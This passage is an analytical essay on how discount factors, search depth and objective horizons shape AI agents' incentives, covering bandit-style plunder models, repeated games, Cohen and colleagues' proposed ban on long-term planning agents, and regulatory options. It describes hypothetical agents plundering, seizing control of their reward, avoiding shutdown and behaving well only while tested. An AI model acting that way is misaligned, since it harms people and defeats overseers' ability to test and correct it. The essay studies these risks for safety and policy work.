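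The two-step agent plans to tax now and plunder in the next period, which is worth 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105. When the next period comes, it makes the same plan again, so it never plunders, just as the planner in the stay-or-go example never goes. Without a terminal value, every replanner that searches at least two steps taxes forever if γ is above 0.9 and plunders at once if it is below.

The one-step agent can also use an approximate terminal value. It taxes if it values an unplundered society at more than 90/0.95, or about 95. But if it counted only the next ten tax payments, its estimate would be 80 and it would plunder.

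An agent with a long objective can also plunder because it expects to lose control. If there is a probability p in each period that someone shuts it down or takes over its territory, it discounts later rewards by a factor of γ(1 − p) per period. With γ = 0.95, plunder becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 5%. Olson's insecure dictator is in the same situation. This is a problem for AI safety because a powerful agent that expects to be replaced has a reason to take what it can first.

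### When people are not worth taxing

The argument also depends on y being low, meaning that the AI loses a lot of income by plundering. An AI that could replace human output with machines would lose less. Suppose machines in the example bring in 5 a period after the plunder. With γ = 0.95, plunder is worth 100 + 95 = 195 and taxing is worth 200, so the agent still taxes. If the machines bring in 6, plunder is worth 214, so the agent plunders. If they bring in 10, as much as the taxes did, no discount factor below 1 makes taxing better.

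Beyond that point, more patience increases the advantage of plunder over permanent taxation. With machines that bring in 12 a period, that advantage is 128 at γ = 0.95 and 288 at γ = 0.99.

The economic argument that a powerful AI would trade with people rather than prey on them relies on comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better than people gains by leaving some work to them, because its own time has more valuable uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, objects that trade protects us only if the AI also can't get what we sell elsewhere with fewer resources.

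Yudkowsky's example is sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI capturing all of that output could leave us our share and lose only a tiny fraction of its energy. For someone with $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. But billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks, and they won't pay $77 for a cookie if a shop sells cookies for less. People also occupy land and use energy that the AI could put to other uses, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that what people produce would be worth as much to the AI as those resources.

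The economist considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people might pay it to limit the harm it does as a side effect. This again requires people to have something the AI wants.

Olson's history is also open to dispute. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones, because real examples such as Stalin and Mao were not trying to maximize profit. An AI's objective might likewise have little to do with human output. Contrary to Olson, farsighted rulers in one formal model of dictatorship end up with a less developed economy, because development eventually threatens their hold on power and they shift their spending toward keeping it.

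### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the table, the agent with a fixed end date can tax for nine periods because nobody expects it to plunder in the tenth. If people expected this and stopped producing anything worth taking in period ten, the agent would do better to plunder in period nine, but people could foresee that too.

Game theorists study this kind of unraveling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Garrido-Merchán (2026), *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two players each get R = 3 a round if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

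If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because nothing comes after. What they do in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, applies however much the players care about later rounds, because it depends on their knowing when the game ends.

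Without a known end, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Against this strategy, cooperating is worth 3/(1−γ), while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Defecting is worth more than cooperating at γ = 0.4 (5.67 versus 5), but cooperating is worth more at γ = 0.6 (7.5 versus 6.5). The condition for taxing rather than plundering has the same form, with plunder as the temptation and a ruined economy as the punishment.

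Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is milder. The tit-for-tat strategy copies the other player's last move, so it punishes a single defection for only one round. The best way to exploit it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which scores higher than always cooperating when γ is below 2/3.

Search depth matters here as it did in the tax example. Suppose a planner with no terminal value faces permanent retaliation if it defects, and γ = 0.6. If it searches one step, it defects, because defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If it searches two steps, its best plan is to cooperate and then defect, which scores 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, against 5.6 for defecting twice. Because it replans every round, it keeps postponing the defection and always cooperates. At γ = 0.4, the same two plans score 5 and 5.4, so the two-step planner defects immediately.

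Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found an effect of this kind in simulations with the same payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, deeper search made their agent much more cooperative. When the agent expected little reciprocity, deeper search slightly reduced cooperation. Looking further ahead helps only if the later steps contain a partner who responds. (Unlike the planner above, these agents choose partly at random and can give weight to the partner's payoff.)

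A high enough γ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs in which each does better than under permanent punishment. With the payoffs above, they could sustain 3 each, but also about 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every γ. A patient superintelligence could therefore settle into a stable arrangement that leaves people barely better off than if it treated them as badly as it could.

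### Players who foresee only a few moves

*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) studies players who can look only a limited number of moves ahead, whereas backward induction assumes they can reason from the end of the game to the beginning. Two players take turns in a game that never ends. On each turn, a player predicts a fixed number of moves following their own and chooses the action with the best discounted average payoff over that window. The players replan every turn and assign no terminal value to the position at the end of the window.

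In a limited forecast equilibrium, players' predictions are correct within their forecast window, including predictions about moves that nobody ends up making. In Jehiel's learning model, players start with several theories about how the game will go, give less credence to those that predict badly, and occasionally make a mistake. Jehiel shows that they almost surely end up in such an equilibrium as mistakes become rarer.

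The predictions cover the player's own later moves as well as the opponent's. The two-step agent in the tax example taxes forever only because it wrongly expects to plunder in the next period. If it knew that it would tax again, taxing now would score 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, so it would plunder now for 100 instead. Correct predictions therefore have to alternate between taxing and plundering. The agent taxes in one period because it will plunder in the next, and it plunders then because it would otherwise tax in the period after that. Society therefore survives for at most one period. More accurate predictions of its own moves make the agent dangerous, even though its search depth and discount factor are unchanged.

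Short foresight can help agents cooperate if what lies beyond the window is treated differently. In *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (1998), Jehiel gives players a vague view of the later future. He represents it as a random element in how they score their options, which works like a noisy terminal value. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation may then be easier to sustain when players are not too patient, the reverse of the usual result. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (2001) shows that limited foresight can sometimes lead to permanent cooperation and cannot lead to permanent defection.

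Heller (2015) lets players choose their foresight, meaning how early they learn when the game will end. If players have some chance of noticing each other's foresight, but not too high a chance, a stable population can include some players who look one step ahead and others who look three, all of whom cooperate early in the game. People may resemble truncated planners too. A reanalysis of 12 experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma found that participants had limited foresight but attached a value to every situation the game could reach. Fewer of them defected when the discount factor was higher.

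Searching further ahead doesn't reliably help or hurt a group of players. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) compares players who look several moves ahead with players who look only at the present one, across five kinds of economic games. In one kind, short-sighted play always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best total outcome, but looking further ahead can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. In other settings, lookahead leads players to cooperate without having arranged to.

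### Learning to outlast other learners

So far the other side has followed a fixed rule or reasoned correctly. In practice, AI agents may face others that are still learning. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent to influence what the others eventually learn. Its objective is the average reward per step as time goes to infinity:

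maximize the limit, as n → ∞, of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(n−1)) / n ]

The long-run average is not discounted, so no finite stretch of time affects it. In the tax example, plunder averages 0 and taxing averages 10, so an agent with this objective would tax.

Kim and colleagues tested the far-sighted agent in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. The opponent was a simple learner that initially favored its own preferred composer. The agent kept choosing its own favorite and earned nothing until the opponent's estimates shifted and the opponent switched to the agent's choice. After that, the agent earned a reward of 2 per step.

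If giving in is worth 1 a step, an agent with discount factor γ gains by holding out for w steps only if γ^w is above one half. The limit is 13 steps at γ = 0.95 and 68 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will hold out for any finite time. The comparison agent, which also modeled the opponent's learning but discounted future rewards, often settled for the opponent's preferred outcome. It did not match the far-sighted agent's results at any value of γ, and values close to 1 made its training unstable.

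When two players had identical interests, far-sightedness helped both, and they consistently found the better of two possible outcomes. When their interests were opposed, it helped the far-sighted player at the other's expense. In simulated sumo wrestling, the far-sighted agent won 60.6% of its matches against the discounting agent and 63.9% against one that ignored its opponent's learning. None of these games was a prisoner's dilemma, so the experiments don't test whether far-sighted agents refrain from plunder. They show that a long objective horizon can make an agent more willing to accept a temporary loss to get its way.

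In an article about the work, MIT's *A far-sighted approach to machine learning*, Kim says that many transient behaviors along the way "don't matter very much in the long run". For people who have to live through the transition, that would be the problem with an agent whose objective was purely a long-run average. (The practical version of the algorithm also tries to limit losses along the way.)

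### Newer experiments

Simulations that directly vary the discount factor, γ, mostly agree with the theory. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), agents on a grid learned from playing their neighbors. Lowering γ reduced cooperation, and agents hardly cooperated at all when γ was 0.7 or below, regardless of how many neighbors they had.

Results from language models are less consistent. Researchers usually describe the horizon in the prompt, often as a chance that the game will end after each round. A 10% chance of ending gives later rounds the same weights as a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The prompt changes the objective the model is asked to pursue in the game but not the objective it was trained on, so the experiments partly measure whether the model acts on the description.

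In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents with stated discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99 decided whether to give something up to help another. Most models, especially those built for step-by-step reasoning, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. But *CoopEval* (2026) found that in repeated games, the chance of another round had little effect on how much models cooperated.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini became less forgiving and OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%. At 75%, which corresponds to γ = 0.25, Gemini always defected and OpenAI's models always cooperated. With the payoffs above, no threat of retaliation could make cooperation worthwhile at that γ, so OpenAI's models were not simply maximizing their own payoff in the game.

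Players can reason backward from the end of a fixed-length game only if they know when it will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged models against backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. The models had cooperated about 90% of the time through all 15 rounds. A correction later explained that the prompts had included the current round number but not when the game would end, so the prediction did not apply and continued cooperation could have been rational.

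## The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call on governments to forbid the most capable agents with long objective horizons. They see the long horizon as the source of the danger, whereas the bandit argument treats it as a reason for restraint. The colleagues include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The lead author, Michael Cohen, had earlier helped design BoMAI, the boxed agent whose objective ends before the door opens.

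The article calls such a system a long-term planning agent, or LTPA. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". This wording comes from a 2024 podcast by the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group, in which the host read the definition to Cohen.

### From reward to control

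The argument starts with an agent that maximizes reward, and with people who can withhold it. Such an agent has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it can. Cohen gave a fuller version in the interview, based on an earlier paper. It applies to an agent that meets five conditions:

1. It comes up with explanations of what it observes at least as well as people do, and checks them against the evidence.
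2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever that is worth the cost.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the process that delivers the reward.
4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly for the agent.
5. Some course of action would let it take over our infrastructure.

Cohen expects an agent like this to take over and set its reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to make interruption less likely. It could always reduce the probability of interruption further by using more energy, but never to zero. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

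The third condition is the most open to doubt. Cohen concedes that it seems less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them any experience they chose. He replies that an agent open-minded about where reward comes from should do better in a complicated world. But a trained network may pursue something other than reward, like the gold coins in Carlsmith's example. Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the argument to LTPAs whatever their goal.

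How strong the incentive is depends on the objective horizon. Suppose an agent has secured a reward of 1 per step, but before each later step there is a 1% chance that people shut it down for good. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), and removing the threat raises this to 1/(1 − γ):

| Discount factor γ | Return with the threat | Return without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
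| 0.95 | 16.8 | 20 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 999% |

An agent with γ = 0.5 has almost no reason to guard its reward against a threat of this size, but it may still have a reason to seize the reward if it can do so quickly. Suppose an agent now receives a reward of 0.1 per step, and a takeover would give it nothing for k steps and 1 per step after that. The takeover gives a higher discounted return if γ^k is above 0.1, which allows up to 3 steps at γ = 0.5 and 229 steps at γ = 0.99. A short objective horizon therefore protects people much better against slow takeovers than against fast ones.

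### Why they do not trust tests

To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it the chance. If the chance is real, the agent may take it and succeed. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, a Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as a dilemma.

An agent may notice that an opportunity to misbehave is fake. If it knows it will be released only if it passes the test, it has a reason to behave well until then. Cohen warns that fake opportunities could work for years and yield hundreds of papers, then fail without warning on the first agent that recognizes them as fake.

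Like deceptive alignment during training, this pretense requires a long objective horizon. An agent whose objective ended with the test would gain nothing by holding back, so it would take the fake opportunity if that appeared to offer more reward before the end. Tests should therefore be more informative about agents with short objective horizons. But testers would have to know in advance that an agent's horizon is short, and they can't infer that from good behavior in the test.

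### What the ban would cover

Cohen and colleagues propose to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production.

Regulators who cannot rely on tests need another way to tell which agents are capable enough to ban. In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating what computing power and training would produce them. Systems trained with clearly less would be exempt. He was vague about the threshold, mentioning 10 to the "20 something" arithmetic operations and then perhaps 10 to the "30 something". He accepted that the ban would also block some safe agents, and said that governments should relax it once researchers know how to build safe LTPAs.

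Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. A model that predicts human writing may need more intelligence than the writer had, but it uses that intelligence to reproduce what a person would do. He allowed that someone might be able to retrain the model to use the extra intelligence in other ways. In 2024, he described language models as a hybrid, technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate people. The exemption fits today's agents less well because developers now reward language models for the results of long tasks, using methods such as GRPO.

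### Three designs under the definition

The long time horizon in the definition of an LTPA refers to the agent's goal, so the definition concerns the objective horizon and sets no minimum search depth.

A one-step planner with an accurate terminal value for γ = 0.99 should count as an LTPA, because it chooses actions for results that may come hundreds of steps later. Planning only one step ahead should not exclude it. Cohen calls long-horizon reinforcement learners the central example of LTPAs, and many of those do not search at all, so a regulator who looked for deep search would miss them.

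A program that searches 1,000 steps ahead with γ = 0.5 would normally fall outside the definition, because its discount is so steep. But if each step is a month-long project, the program still gives substantial weight to results several months away, and the definition does not specify how long "long" is. The developer could also turn the program into an LTPA just by raising γ, because it already searches far enough ahead to find long plans and would then give more weight to their later results.

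A model trained on short episodes may or may not be an LTPA. If training treats cutoffs as interruptions, as it did for Hopper, the objective extends past the episode and the model can be an LTPA. If the learning target stops at the cutoff and no outer loop selects for later results, the designers have not built an LTPA. The model might still have learned a longer-term goal that did not reduce its reward in training. Read literally, the definition excludes such a model because nobody designed it to prefer plans for their long-term results, but it would be just as hard to test as an LTPA.

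BoMAI would be exempt too. Cohen said in the interview that people could build such an agent, but that it would be too closed off to interact quickly with the economy. His host expected businesses to prefer agents without this constraint.

### What the power-seeking theorem adds

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek survival, energy and computing resources, because these help with almost any goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that makes a version of this claim precise. Suppose choice A leaves an agent with every option that choice B does, up to a relabeling of states, plus others. Then for most reward functions, in a sense the theorem defines, A is at least as likely as B to be optimal.

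A small example shows where the horizon enters. An agent can shut down, which gives a reward of x at every later step. Or it can go to a junction, which gives a reward of h once and leads to three places where it can stay forever, for y₁, y₂ or y₃ per step. If we multiply both returns by 1 − γ, the junction is better when

(1−γ)h + γ × max(y₁, y₂, y₃) > x

Now draw all five rewards at random between 0 and 1. The chance that x is below the left-hand side equals the left-hand side's average. On average h is 1/2 and the largest of the three y's is 3/4, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability

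(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This is 50% at γ = 0, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and close to 75% as γ approaches 1. With 99 places beyond the junction instead of three, it is still 50% at γ = 0 but gets close to 99% as γ approaches 1.

The formula contains γ but no search depth. The theorem concerns optimal policies for a given discount factor or for the long-run average reward, and it applies however an agent arrives at its policy. In the example, a one-step planner with an exact terminal value avoids shutdown as often as a planner with unlimited search. Without a terminal value, the one-step planner only compares h with x, so it avoids shutdown half the time at any γ. The theorem therefore supports the LTPA definition's concern with objectives, but gives no reason to limit search itself.

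This is weaker support for a prediction about any particular agent. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained network may be far from optimal or pursue something other than its reward. An agent can also keep its options open without harming anyone. The step from an incentive to a catastrophe depends more on Cohen's five conditions.

### Short-term AI as a counterweight

Even if long-term agents want power, they may not be able to get it. In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people could compete with a long-term AI system by using short-term ones. They think the world is so unpredictable that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. In their view, AI's advantage is largest on well-defined tasks with quick results, and people can use AI for those tasks too. A company or government would set its own long-term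 strategy and leave the coding, analysis and persuasion to short-term systems.

The robot experiments offer some support for the first step, since prediction errors accumulate with each simulated step. But with a good learned estimate, Singh's planner reached goals far beyond its search without predicting the whole route. A long-term AI could likewise favor money, allies and computing power because they are useful in most futures, without knowing which future it will face.

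Singh's network, however, learned such an estimate from many recorded movements through the same two rooms, and no comparable record of takeovers exists. Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger for plans that depend on the details of unfamiliar situations than for general preparations like gathering resources.

Critics in the discussion replied that training pressure would lengthen horizons. An agent that can run a project for a year is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour, so developers have a reason to reward longer-term results. YouTube has already done this with its recommender. Horizons can also lengthen without the developer intending it, because an outer loop can select for longer ones, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. If this happens to the tools that people rely on as a counterweight, those tools will become long-term systems too.

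The word "short-term" is also ambiguous in this debate, because it can describe either an agent's task or the objective that the task serves. An adviser that scores each proposal by its expected effect in ten years works on a short task, but its advice serves a long-term objective. People who want help with strategy will want advisers like that. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on people continuing to set the long-term goal and being able to tell when an adviser's estimates serve a different one.

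### Long horizons in rules since 2024

Neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted the ban, but the EU uses similar wording for a much milder purpose. Its 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) lists 14 model capabilities that developers should treat as potential sources of large-scale risk. The seventh is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act.

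The code's glossary does not define "long-horizon". Since the phrase appears among capabilities, it is natural to read it as how well a model can plan for distant results if it tries, which is different from both search depth and objective horizon. An evaluator might try to measure this with a measure like METR's time horizon, which concerns task length and has the limits described earlier.

A separate list covers propensities, or what a model tends to do. It includes misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to having its goals changed, but nothing about how far into the future a model's goals extend. The factors that the code names under loss of control include deception and self-improvement, but not long-horizon planning. A developer could therefore follow the code without assessing a model's objective horizon.

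The code also relies on evidence from tests, which Cohen and colleagues distrust when a model can recognize a careful test. It asks evaluators to minimize the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming, and it expects most models to undergo outside evaluation. This approach is reasonable for models that cannot yet recognize such a test.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright US ban on superintelligence, rather than on long-term planning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial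 superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal rules are in place and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

"Plan" here again refers to a capability. A system that could plan a takeover on request would fall under the ban even if it had no goals beyond the present conversation. The ban is therefore broader than one on LTPAs, and would cover Cohen's pure imitators if they were capable enough. Regulators also would not have to establish what goals a system has.

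The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. None of these concerns a planning or objective horizon. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. Adding long-horizon planning to the list would face the same objection if lawmakers measured it by task length, since current agents can finish tasks that take a person a week.

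### Capping autonomous action

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the fear of long-term planning agents but proposes to limit the number of actions an agent takes before a person has to step in, which is easier to observe than long-term planning. Osogami notes that the only specific measure of capability Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training. Agents increasingly get their abilities from computation while they run, which a training threshold does not count.

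Counting that computation would not work well either. Developers keep reducing how much is needed, agents can store results and reuse them, and an agent that has found a good sequence of steps by searching can train its network to produce the whole sequence at once. Such training would also defeat a limit on search depth.

In the simplest version of Osogami's rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, count toward the limit, but writing single tokens and reasoning internally need not. A developer would submit to a regulator the set of actions the agent may take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

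The evidence would be hard to collect. With 100 possible actions, there are 10 billion sequences of five, so developers could test only a tiny sample. Raising the limit from 10 actions to 1,000, one action at a time, would take 990 rounds, or 19 years at one round a week. Osogami says the rule is intended to slow the growth of autonomy and presents it as a baseline for further work. It does not yet cover agents that happen to work together without a common controller.

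The cap doesn't directly limit the planning horizon or the objective horizon. An agent allowed ten actions can plan a thousand before taking the first. If it has a long-run terminal value, it will use its ten actions to reach the state that is best for the distant future, then continue after a person approves the next ten. The human check still helps if reviewers can recognize a harmful plan from its parts, because a plan that needs a thousand actions must pass a hundred reviews.

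Osogami also suggests building the cap into the agent's objective, so that it finishes within the limit or shuts down. This would shorten the objective horizon, but with two side effects. An agent may act destructively when it knows the end has come, as the agent in the tax-or-plunder example did when it plundered in its last period. Small extensions of the limit can also change behavior abruptly. Carroll and colleagues' system had a reason to convert Bob only once its horizon grew from two steps to three, so evidence from T − 1 steps would have been falsely reassuring about T steps.

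### What a regulator could inspect

Each of these quantities leaves different traces:

| What a rule limits | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| search depth | planner settings, search logs, written reasoning | planning inside the network, or a terminal value that makes search unnecessary |
| objective horizon | discount factor, learning targets at cutoffs, source of the reward, how developers choose between versions | long-term goals that training never rewarded |
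| autonomous operation | logs of actions and human approvals | aims that extend past the next approval |
| ability on long tasks | results on tasks that people have timed | what the agent is trying to achieve |

To check search depth, inspectors would need access to the inside of the network as well as to the planner's code, since a network can look several moves ahead without any search, as Leela's policy network does. The EU code already provides for some of this access. It calls for evaluators to get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and it treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Its list of information for evaluators includes relevant training data but does not specifically mention the reward function or how the training code handles a time limit. The reward function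 and the handling of time limits would reveal more about the objective horizon than any amount of data on search.

A legal maximum for γ would be easy to check, but a developer could evade it by setting γ = 0 and putting the long-term value into the immediate reward, as MONA does with approval. Inspectors would have to ask how the developer arrived at that reward. They could also test the finished agent by offering it a small reward now or a larger one later, at various delays, although an agent that recognized the test could hide its preference for the larger, later reward.

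The limit would also have to specify the length of a step. With γ = 0.997, MuZero's objective in Atari covers about 22 seconds. For an agent that makes one decision a day, the same γ gives an objective that covers 333 days.
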